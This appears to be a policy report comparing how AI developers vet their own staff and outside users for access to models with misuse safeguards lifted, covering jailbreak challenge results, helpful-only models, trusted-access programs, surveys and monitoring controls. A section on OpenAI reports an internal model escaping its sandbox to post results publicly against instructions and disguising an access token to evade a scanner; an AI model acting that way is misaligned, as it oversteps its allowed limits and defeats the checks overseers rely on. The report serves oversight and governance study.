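# Do AI developers hold their own staff to the same tests as outsiders for access to models without misuse safeguards?

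## What safeguards are switched off, for whom, and what equal treatment would mean

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build large language models, which are AI systems that answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of the knowledge in these models that helps a virologist or a network defender can also help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's systems. The developers therefore add safeguards against misuse, but they lift them for some people. Outsiders usually have to apply through programs whose requirements are at least partly public. The developers' own employees and contractors may get the same access, but the companies publish much less about how. Comparing the tests for the two groups first requires knowing exactly what a developer switches off.

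### The layers, and what is left without them

A member of the public who asks a commercial model for help with a nerve agent faces three safeguards. The first is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The second is a misuse classifier, a separate system that reads the model's inputs and outputs and blocks or flags prohibited content. The third is account monitoring, in which the developer searches past use for abuse that the live checks missed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safety preparations for its GPT-6 Astra model, lists the same layers as refusals, classifiers and offline detection. Monitoring is useful even where classifiers already run, because live classifiers must be fast and use little compute. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers its protections against chemical, biological,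 radiological and nuclear misuse, notes that offline classifiers can do better because they don't have those limits.

The layers also affect one another. For example, OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it judges to be higher risk.

If a developer removes only the blocking classifiers, the user has classifier-free access, but the model may still refuse requests. How often it refuses varies a good deal between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get round refusals of harmful cyber requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that similar tests, which OpenAI ran without its production safeguards, measure only one layer of protection.

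A helpful-only model lacks a different safeguard, the training to refuse. It either never had that training or has lost it, so it complies with nearly any request. Making one is not hard for a developer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers took gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company was releasing publicly, and added a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The removal is not always complete. Anthropic found in 2026 that one of its helpful-only models still occasionally refused some biology tasks.

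In July 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign on its own, using the helpful-only version, which fell well short. The fully trained model still refused the tasks, so testing it could not have shown whether it was capable of them. An employee with classifier-free access would have met the same refusals.

Companies do not always distinguish classifier-free access from helpful-only models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations with identical weights: Fable, which is for the public, and Mythos, which relaxes certain biology and cybersecurity safeguards for vetted users. One passage describes Mythos as having no safeguards, yet in Anthropic's tests it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. As this report uses the terms, Mythos is close to classifier-free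 access in particular fields and is not a helpful-only model.

A developer can stop blocking a person's requests and still record them, as Anthropic says it does for the outside customers it exempts. Without this monitoring, the developer can't check afterwards what the person did.

### How much the safeguards hold back

The clearest public comparison is from 2025, though its models and classifiers are now old. Anthropic invited the public to defeat an early set of its classifiers and extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The participants were red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that defeats the safeguards across many questions. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours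 or more, and the average was 50.

Anthropic then scored the answers with a rubric that counted details a helpful-only model repeatedly gives, such as a temperature or the right precursor chemical. The pass mark ranged from 3 to 6 points, depending on the question. The table is ordered from the widest gap to the narrowest.

| Question | Helpful-only model (mean score) | Successful jailbreaks (mean score) | Difference |
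|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 8.25 | 6.2 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.4 |

The helpful-only model did better on seven of the eight questions, with the widest gap on question 6. These gaps probably overstate the protection, because participants moved on once an answer passed and had no reason to improve it. A smaller bias understates it, because the jailbreak column averages only the answers that passed. That may be why the jailbreak answers scored higher on question 2. Anthropic later deployed smaller classifiers than those in the challenge and tuned them to raise fewer false alarms, so they may have been easier to beat.

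A second experiment in the same report tested how much the difference matters to a beginner. Anthropic gave 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. The helpful-only group did significantly better than both. The groups were small, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as weak.

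So someone with a helpful-only exemption immediately gets what a skilled attacker could get only in part, after days of work. Neither experiment included a group with the classifiers off and the refusals intact. The results for such a group would presumably fall somewhere in between, depending on how well the refusals held.

The potential harm from misuse has grown since then. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it thought the version of its Mythos 5 model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

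### Why anyone needs the access

The most basic reason to test a model without refusals is that a model scores nothing on a question it declines, even if it knows the answer. In its tests of biological and chemical risk for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that refusals lowered results in red-teaming and in some automated evaluations, so it took several scores from an earlier helpful-only version instead. OpenAI had a further reason with gpt-oss. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the refusals, so the risks that mattered were those of the helpful-only version.

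The people who build classifiers also need access, because they have to know what a dangerous answer looks like. In one of its tests, Anthropic counted a response as harmful if it contained at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer to the same question, so someone had to generate that answer first. Red-teamers testing how well refusals hold up on their own need the classifiers off during the test.

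Outside customers' more ordinary complaint is that classifiers block legitimate work. A defender looking for exploitable flaws in her own company's software asks much the same questions as an attacker would. When Anthropic retrained a classifier in 2025 to stop newly discovered jailbreaks, its false positive rate on advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A scientist who has a fifth of her harmless questions blocked has a real reason to ask for an exemption, meaning a decision or technical setting that reduces safeguards for a person, team or account.

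Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that frontier companies often use helpful-only models for internal research and development because unrestricted models are more valuable there. Developers would probably refuse an outside applicant who gave only that reason.

### Who is inside and who is outside

Four groups of people receive exemptions. The first is staff, meaning the developer's own employees. The second is contractors, who work for the developer through vendors or on temporary contracts, for instance as data labellers who rate a model's answers. The third is outside evaluators, including government institutes, who test the developer's models while working for someone else. The fourth is outside customers and researchers, who get exemptions through "trusted access" programs, which vet them first.

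*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. That line is clear on paper, but it is less obvious whether a labeller employed by a vendor belongs to the organization. To test Mythos 5.1, Anthropic drew on its own STEM Fellows, panels of internal and external experts, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had access to the model for ten business days, with its reasoning visible. Participants in the human-run biology and chemistry tests generally worked with a helpful-only version. An outside expert on one of those panels may well have had more dangerous access than most Anthropic employees need for their daily work.

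Outsiders can receive confidential information as well as model access. Anthropic gave unpublished material to the reviewers for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Contractors are perhaps the hardest group to classify as insiders or outsiders, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large failure involving them.

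Fable and Mythos share their weights, so at Anthropic the public and trusted users get the same model with different safeguards. A developer could in principle apply the permissive configuration to any account, because no technical constraint determines who gets it.

### Four tests, applied to one request

In a hypothetical case, an engineer on a developer's staff and a university virologist each ask for six weeks of access to the developer's newest model without classifiers. Both want to find out how often the biology classifier blocks harmless questions about influenza vaccines. The developer can apply four tests to each of them: vetting, justification, scope and oversight.

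Vetting establishes who the person is. For the virologist, the developer has to confirm that she exists, that the university employs her and that her accounts are secure. Anthropic, for example, looks at an applicant's organization, compliance with its policies and information security. The engineer passed some checks when the company hired him, but those may have mostly covered whether he could do the job, and perhaps nobody has checked him since.

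Justification means giving a reason for needing the access. The virologist writes hers down for a reviewer who has never met her. The engineer may mention his to a manager who wants the work finished, or he may not have to give one because his whole team already has the setting. Stix and colleagues want companies to sort staff into access tiers by necessity and potentially by security clearance, which would amount to justification and vetting for insiders.

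Scope covers which model, which tasks and how long. The virologist might get one account with only the biology classifier off for the six weeks. The engineer's setting might lift every classifier on every model and never expire. Kwon and Casper describe a general contrast of this kind, in which outside access is tiered, metered and runs through defined interfaces, while internal users can in some cases change system prompts and behavioral guidelines themselves.

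Oversight depends on whether the developer logs the use, whether anyone reviews the logs, and what the reviewers look for. Unread logs will help a later investigation but will not stop misuse as it happens. OpenAI monitors all internal use of Astra in which the model operates tools, and the system alerts people who can halt the work. Its stated target is misalignment, roughly the model acting beyond what its users authorized, so it might not flag an engineer who deliberately asked for something harmful.

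The engineer does not necessarily face easier tests. A developer could require him to justify his access in writing, end that access after six weeks and have a colleague from another team read his prompts. Separating the tests matters because a company can be strict on one and lax on another, and a single word like "vetted" doesn't show the difference.

### Two senses of parity

In the strict sense, equal treatment means identical criteria for staff and outsiders. A staff engineer would fill in the same form as an outside virologist, the same reviewer would read both, and both exemptions would end on the same day. An auditor could verify this by comparing the two files. But some checks wouldn't screen staff at all, since a developer's own employee would always pass a check on whether the applicant's organization is legitimate. Staff and outsiders who pass the same checks can also pose different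 risks. The engineer may know how the monitoring works or be able to change the settings, which is part of the insider threat, the risk that someone with authorized access misuses, steals or sabotages a model.

In the looser sense, equal treatment means equivalent assurance. The checks may differ, but the remaining risk must be about the same. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, uses similar wording. As Anthropic quoted the policy in 2025, a company that gives trusted users a model with reduced safeguards must show that other controls "provide equivalent levels of assurance". The policy's examples of such controls are user vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response plans. Anthropic wrote that rule to compare exempt users with ordinary users who are still subject to the classifiers. Comparing employees with outside applicants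 extends the rule beyond that purpose.

Equivalent assurance suits the facts better because the two people are in different positions, but it is much harder to verify. Somebody has to judge how much risk remains in each case, and Anthropic concedes in the same 2025 document that nobody can yet confidently quantify the risk of catastrophic misuse. A developer could claim equivalence in good faith and be wrong, and an outsider who cannot see the internal controls could not tell. Whether insiders deserve different treatment at all is disputed, but even the looser standard rules out some arrangements. The developer might reasonably excuse the engineer from the form if someone outside his team reads his logs. It could not excuse him from the form, the end date and the log review all at once without putting something else in their place.

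## What companies say about staff access when asked

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, surveys AI companies for its AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades them from A to F. It has published companies' answers in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. In the survey, companies can tick a box to report that staff must apply for access to helpful-only models.

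### The questionnaire and who returned it

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had replies from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer listed as Z.ai in later editions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not reply. Anthropic and Google DeepMind replied for the December edition (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2025). For the July 2026 edition (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026), Meta replied for the first time and xAI did not reply.

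The questionnaire in the two later editions has 34 questions. Sixteen are about whistleblowing and only three are about internal deployment. All three concern "broad" internal deployment, which the institute defines as many teams having a model for normal use. It distinguishes this from development access, where only the teams testing a model or developing it further can use it. Helpful-only models may well be available only to a few such teams, so a company could reasonably decide that the questions don't cover these models.

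The most relevant question is which safeguards the company requires for broad internal deployment of its frontier models. Companies could tick as many of these as applied:

- misuse safeguards that run while the model is in use, including those for cyber and biological risks;
- restrictions on helpful-only models, "only granting time-bound access to staff that apply with a legitimate research need";
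- logging everything staff send and receive, and keeping it for 30 days or more;
- no logging so far, but an official written plan to start once models reach a set level of capability;
- analysis of all internal use for abnormal activity, such as harmful use or an AI system unexpectedly acting in the real world;
- live monitoring that automatically edits or regenerates suspicious outputs;
- none of these;
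- something else, with space to describe it.

### What each company answered

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Misuse safeguards, helpful-only restriction, logging, analysis, live monitoring | Helpful-only restriction, logging | Misuse safeguards, logging, analysis, live monitoring |
| xAI | Logging | Misuse safeguards, helpful-only restriction | Did not reply |
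| OpenAI | Referred to its safety framework | Referred to its safety framework | Referred to its answer on cyber capability and agent monitoring |
| Anthropic | Did not reply | Safeguards vary with the case | Safeguards vary with the case |
| Google DeepMind | Did not reply | No published answer | No published answer |
| Meta | Did not reply | Did not reply | No published answer |

In July 2025, Zhipu was the only company to tick the survey box for requiring staff to apply for access to a helpful-only model. Two companies ticked it in December, and the order of the answers the Future of Life Institute published indicates that they were xAI and Z.ai. None of the answers published in 2026 includes it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had the highest overall grades in 2026, have therefore never claimed in this survey to have this rule. They may still have it, since two of them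 answered in prose and the other two seem to have skipped the question.

In both 2025 editions, OpenAI referred to its reply to the previous question, which cited its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles severe risks. OpenAI said that models at the framework's Critical level, or forecast to reach it, need additional safety and security controls during development, whether or not it releases them. It had no such model at the time, so an OpenAI employee who wanted a helpful-only model in 2025 could not have learned from the answer what to do.

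In 2026 OpenAI gave a different answer about models with High cybersecurity capability, the level below Critical. It said that internal use of such models deserves attention because a capable model might copy itself out of the company or sabotage its research, "not because of misuse". OpenAI also said that its monitor for internal coding agents looks for misalignment and for breaches of company policy on security and compliance. An engineer who asked a coding agent for help with a pathogen might set off an alert. OpenAI did not say whether the monitor also covers helpful-only models that staff use in other ways.

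Anthropic said it has a "nuanced rigorous approach" to safeguards, which depend on the product surface (roughly, the tool used to access the model), the classifier, the type of harm and the use case. This suggests that some classifiers are on and others off in different parts of the company. That may be sensible, because an employee drafting emails and one testing a biology classifier need different settings. But Anthropic did not say who chooses the settings, or whether an employee has to ask. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is more specific about the conditions for lifting safeguards for trusted users.

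### The helpful-only box against the four tests

The box covers justification fairly well. Staff have to apply to someone and must have a legitimate research need, which would exclude an engineer who just finds the unrestricted model more convenient. It also covers part of scope, because the access expires. But a company could tick it even if access lasts a year, and the wording doesn't limit which tasks staff may do with the model.

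The helpful-only restriction doesn't cover vetting. A company could truthfully tick that box if it approved every employee with a plausible project, without checking the person's background, the security of their accounts or whether they had recently resigned. The box doesn't cover oversight either, although three others do. In December 2025 xAI apparently ticked the helpful-only restriction and left those three blank. According to that answer, an xAI researcher would have had to justify the access, but xAI did not claim to keep any record of what the researcher then asked the model.

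The wording also applies only to helpful-only models. The hypothetical engineer who wanted six weeks without the biology classifier was asking for classifier-free access, so a company could tick this box and still let him switch the classifier off himself. The box for misuse safeguards is closer to his case, but it doesn't mention exemptions, so a company with classifiers on by default could tick it even if it turned them off freely. It is also unclear whether "staff" includes contractors.

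### Internal use, release and the timing of outside tests

The Future of Life Institute also asked companies how their risk management for broad internal deployment compares with that for external deployment. In the answers it published for July 2025, Zhipu said its formal requirements were less strict for internal use, and xAI said it had no formal requirements for internal use. In December, one company said it had none and another said it required the same effort for both. In 2026, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) again described its internal requirements as "less stringent".

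Even if a company replies that it makes the same effort for internal use and release, its staff and customers may not face the same safeguards. The options for formal requirements list situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is under test), scheming, cyber-offense and, in one option, automated AI research. These are mostly dangers from the model itself. A company could assess all of them with equal care before internal use and before release, and still give its biologists a model that it would not give customers.

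The third question was whether outside safety tests finished before or after broad internal deployment. In July 2025, one company answered "after" and another said that only the tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offense had finished beforehand. In December, one of the three published answers was before, one was after and one was partly before. OpenAI answered "after" in 2026, and the institute recommended that it evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

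If outside tests finish after a model is opened to staff, many employees use it for ordinary work while evaluators are still looking for its dangers. But waiting for every outside test would keep staff off the model until shortly before its release, because OpenAI gives evaluators the final launch candidates as well as early versions, and those candidates exist only late in development. A company could still test an earlier version before opening it to many teams, which seems to be what the institute wanted from OpenAI.

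### Outside evaluators had to answer for more

The institute collected much more detail about outside evaluators than about exempt staff. It asked about the highest level of technical access any evaluator received, the longest continuous period of access, query caps, publishing terms and whether the company logged evaluators' use.

In 2026 OpenAI and Meta said the highest level of access they gave outside evaluators was to a helpful-only or base model (one without the later training that makes it refuse). Google DeepMind said it had switched off only those safeguards that run during use and are relevant to each evaluator's field. All three gave evaluators higher quotas than the public but still capped them. Two companies reported that the longest continuous access was more than two weeks. None of the companies published comparable figures for employees with helpful-only models.

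Google DeepMind also described a due diligence process for each outside tester, which covers financial and governance ties. The process is meant to ensure that the tester is independent, and it would not necessarily reveal that someone intended to misuse the model.

Outside evaluators may have faced less oversight than staff. In December 2025 three companies, including Google DeepMind, said they did not log or keep evaluators' prompts or the responses, to protect the evaluators' intellectual property. OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible. Google DeepMind repeated its answer in 2026, adding that evaluators share prompts and responses where both sides have agreed to it. Evaluators with confidential tests have good reason not to want logs. But without logs, an outside organization can use a model with reduced safeguards and leave no record with the developer, whereas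 Z.ai, for one, says it logs all internal use.

### How much the answers can prove

The companies' answers are self-reported. The companies also had a reason to make their answers look good, because the institute counts replying to the survey as one of its indicators and gives the replies to the experts who assign the grades. This would tempt a company to tick a box that was only roughly true. Companies evidently do sometimes give unflattering answers, since xAI admitted in July 2025 that it had no formal requirements for internal deployment.

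The changes from one edition to the next are a better reason for caution. xAI ticked only logging in July 2025, and about four months later it apparently ticked two other safeguards but not logging. Zhipu went from five safeguards to two and then to four. It seems likelier that different people filled in the form, or that the same people read the boxes differently, than that both companies dropped and adopted controls that quickly. The published tables may also contain mistakes. In the 2026 edition, a reply about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro appears twice, once where OpenAI's answer should be.

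A tick shows that a company said publicly that it had a rule. That has some value, because a former employee or an investigator could later contradict the claim. But a tick doesn't show how many people applied, how many the company turned down, who decided, or whether anyone removed the access when it expired. A company that approved every application would get the same tick as a company that approved one in ten.

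A missing answer is even weaker evidence. Google DeepMind's could mean that the company has no such safeguards, that its lawyers objected to the question, or that nobody got round to answering it.

### The frameworks of Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. These should be more reliable than questionnaire answers, since a company drafts them carefully and can expect to be held to them. The institute's 2026 report summarizes what each company wrote about controls on internal use.

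Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework to version 3.1 in April 2026. Once a model reaches a set level of stealth and situational awareness, the company will also consider high-risk internal deployments in its risk assessment. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. These measures address models that evade their overseers, not employees who use a helpful-only model to plan an attack. The summary does not mention who may have access to helpful-only models.

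In the second version of its framework, Meta promises to assess regularly whether internal use of its frontier models could cause a catastrophe, and to give the relevant authorities a summary where appropriate. The assessments are to draw particularly on monitoring of internal use, so Meta presumably intends to keep some record of that use, which is relevant to oversight. The institute reports no requirement that employees justify their access to a model with reduced safeguards, and no limit on how long the access lasts.

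The institute found no public plan from xAI for monitoring and controlling internal deployment. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI sets numerical thresholds for a few severe risks and promises to shut a system down fully until the company has a more targeted response, but the summary contains nothing about rules for staff.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks under nine headings, none of which is staff access to models without safeguards. All twelve frameworks include deployment mitigations, which METR describes as measures against the "unauthorized use" of dangerous capabilities. Eleven include security measures to keep model weights from unauthorized actors. An engineer exempted from safeguards is authorized, so he could misuse a model without breaching either kind of protection.

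Neither comparison was designed to find rules on exemptions. The institute's summary covered controls on misaligned models, and METR's comparison came out before the current versions of Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks. One of the three documents could therefore contain a sentence on staff access that neither comparison includes. If so, that sentence is much less prominent than the rules on who outside the company may use a model.

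## OpenAI's vetting of outside security workers and its rules for staff

OpenAI has published an application form, legal terms and a list of review criteria for outsiders who want fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. It does not appear to have published equivalents for employees. Its public statements about employees appear in several documents, most of which deal with what a model might do on its own.

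OpenAI's program for outside security workers, Trusted Access for Cyber, began as a pilot in February 2026. It covers defensive work that a system's owner has authorized, such as penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), malware analysis and vulnerability research. The virologist who wanted the biology classifier turned off could not get that through this program.

### The application

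Individuals can apply for themselves, and organizations can apply for a team. OpenAI relied on automated identity checks for the pilot. In April it added further tiers for people willing to do more to prove that they are defenders, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* (2026). It planned to extend the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work.

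Suppose that a bank's security team applies. On the organization form, which includes the terms in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, the bank identifies itself and a main contact, describes its relationship with OpenAI and explains how it plans to use the access. The contact then attests to four things:

- she has made reasonable inquiries and believes the answers are accurate and complete;
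- she has the authority to sign and has obtained the internal approvals she needs;
- she will tell OpenAI in writing as soon as she learns that an answer is wrong or out of date;
- the bank accepts the legal terms.

After she submits the form, she goes through a government ID check and gives basic business information. If the bank gives a false answer, or doesn't correct one that has become untrue, it is in material breach of its contract.

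OpenAI then reviews the request. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber*, its help page for applicants, it considers identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion isn't really about safety, so a competent and honest applicant could presumably be turned down because her work would benefit few people besides her employer.

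OpenAI would have had little trouble identifying most of the first organizations to join. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Goldman Sachs and others. The company also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so they could test its capabilities and safeguards. Smaller security firms could apply for a share of $10 million in usage credits, which OpenAI wanted to give to teams with a proven record of fixing vulnerabilities.

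### What approval unlocks

When GPT-5.5 was its current model, OpenAI offered three levels of access. The default was GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards, which OpenAI considered enough for most defensive work, including reviewing code and checking that a patch works. OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, with stronger verification and account-level controls, to penetration testers and red teams, who may have to prove that an attacker could exploit a weakness. Approval for the middle level did not include access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, and no customer could get it just by signing a contract.

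None of these levels gives access to a helpful-only model. OpenAI warns applicants that approval does not remove all safeguards or refusals. If a clearly defensive request is still blocked, the user can send support the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. OpenAI trained at least one of the special cyber variants, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to be more permissive, so these variants are not simply the usual models with classifiers removed. An approved penetration tester therefore gets a model that refuses less in cybersecurity and presumably behaves much as usual in other fields.

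OpenAI restricted access further for GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI said on September 1, 2026 that only a small group of testers would have the model's most advanced cybersecurity features at first. Others would get access later through Daybreak Blue, an access level in OpenAI's cyber defense program, Daybreak. Trusted Access for Cyber governs Daybreak.

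Astra's capabilities explain the caution. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI said its published results were for Daybreak Blue access, not the default version. In separate tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web page. OpenAI did not explain in that post how it had chosen the first testers, so at launch the criteria for giving outsiders the most dangerous access were also unpublished.

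### What the bank must do about its own employees

OpenAI allows access only for approved "internal users", which here means the customer's own staff (the bank's analysts), not OpenAI's employees.

The bank may give access only to personnel with a valid need for it. Those personnel must use it for defensive purposes, on systems that the bank owns or has explicit permission to test. The bank may not resell the access, build it into a product or pass it to its customers. OpenAI tells organizations to do this work in a separate workspace that carries none of their customer traffic.

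The government version of the program has narrower limits. Contractors and cybersecurity vendors may use it only to support the approved government mission, not for their own corporate security.

The bank is responsible for everything that happens under its approved accounts and must report suspected misuse immediately. If someone's use of those accounts breaks the terms and harms a third party, the bank must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. The bank therefore has a strong financial reason to choose its analysts carefully. OpenAI can also suspend the access at its own discretion without a refund.

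OpenAI leaves some of the vetting to the customer under this arrangement. It checks the contact's ID and approves specific user accounts, but the bank decides which of its analysts need the access. The published terms don't require a background check on each analyst.

### Misuse safeguards in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's main internal rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). They cover biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

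For models that reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, the framework's table of safeguards requires protection against misuse before external deployment but not for internal use. It requires security controls whether or not OpenAI deploys the model externally. For a High cybersecurity model, it also requires safeguards against misalignment, but only before *large-scale* internal deployment.

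OpenAI could therefore give an employee a model rated High for biology with the misuse classifiers off and still comply with that table, as long as the company's security controls were good enough. Those controls can determine which employees have access to the model at all, though.

The Critical level is stricter. The 2025 table requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified them. When OpenAI said in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, it paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet OpenAI's new security controls. That decision was about which activities could continue, and OpenAI did not say whether it also reconsidered which employees could take part.

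OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1. It wrote that it had to address two dangers, both during development and before deployment: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorized actions. Taken literally, the first danger includes malicious employees. But OpenAI then stressed that the danger from the model applies to internal development as well as external deployment, and it did not say the same about malicious people. The protections against misuse it then described, such as broader refusals for higher-risk accounts, suit customers much better than staff.

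By November 18, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both had this rating, according to EconoTimes, which also published *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A new version could settle how its misuse rules apply to staff.

### Screening and authorization

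OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, comes closest to a public rule on which employees may use a model. In it, OpenAI says it screens employees and contractors, trains them regularly and watches for unusual activity. Only authorized personnel may use a model's unreleased parameters (the numbers it learned in training) through an interface. OpenAI regularly reviews their permissions, limits how fast they can use the interface and monitors their use. It protects the parameters themselves with measures such as encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logs.

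At least on paper, contractors are screened, as employees are, which the Future of Life Institute's survey left unclear. But the document doesn't describe what the screening covers, what makes someone authorized or who decides. It also doesn't distinguish between using a model with its misuse safeguards and using it without them, so an engineer with permission to use an unreleased model might have every classifier on or none.

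OpenAI says it applies the framework's risk assessments to models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" for risks that come from evading oversight. Evading oversight appears to mean a model getting around its controls, so the exception wouldn't obviously cover an employee using a helpful-only model to plan an attack.

### An internal model that OpenAI withdrew and restored

OpenAI has taken a model away from its own staff at least once, after opening it to limited, monitored internal use. The model, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), can work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry.

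In one internal test, the model was instructed to post its results only to the workplace messaging tool Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. In another case, it split an access token into two disguised pieces to avoid detection by a security scanner.

OpenAI paused internal access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the model's work throughout a task. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access.

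The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if they decide the alarm was false. This is reasonable when the model is misbehaving, but a user who was misusing the model would be the one reviewing the alert.

OpenAI didn't say how many employees had access to the model before or after the pause, so "limited" could mean ten researchers or several hundred. It also didn't say which teams they were on or what they had to do to get access.

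### Monitoring and Control Room

OpenAI changed part of this in August, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Automated investigators now look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

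The most serious alerts now go to people other than the user, and an employee who used a model to steal data could plausibly set one off. But OpenAI guarantees this monitoring only where models use tools, so an employee who only read an answer about growing a virus might fall outside it. The monitoring also takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the models it covers.

In the same post, OpenAI mentioned reducing "standing privileges", meaning permissions held permanently rather than for a particular task. This could be a limit on the scope of employees' access. But OpenAI listed it among changes to the research environment and didn't say whether it meant people's accounts, software accounts or both.

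On November 9 OpenAI announced a further control, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system tracks the jobs in which researchers run models and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains the steps. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives the job's code an ID. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that ID is still authorized. If Control Room goes down, OpenAI's research models stop producing output.

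Any research job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, described full safety cases as an ideal the company was still working towards, so the approved ones may be fairly basic. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned models.

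A researcher at OpenAI therefore needs approval to start such a job, but the requirement applies to the job and not to the researcher. OpenAI might approve one safety case for a fifty-person project without considering whether all fifty people should have access to the model. Raj's account also doesn't include a rule for researchers who use a model without running it as an agent.

OpenAI's latest overall account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, keeps much the same division. Its heading on internal deployment is about testing alignment and monitoring behavior, while misuse comes up in the heading on external deployment, though headings alone are weak evidence. EconoTimes reported in more detail that a model has to pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment. OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect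 unsafe actions, and employees can then use it with the internet and company systems.

### The two sides on the four tests

The table compares what OpenAI has made public about each group. It may have stricter rules for staff than it has published.

| Test | Outside security workers | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | ID check and a review of the applicant; customers choose which of their staff need access | Screening of employees and contractors, with no public details |
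| Justification | A description of the planned work, which OpenAI reviews | A safety case for agentic research jobs; no public rule on individual need |
| Scope | Approved accounts and defensive work on authorized systems; no stated end date | Authorized personnel only; no public limit on tasks or duration |
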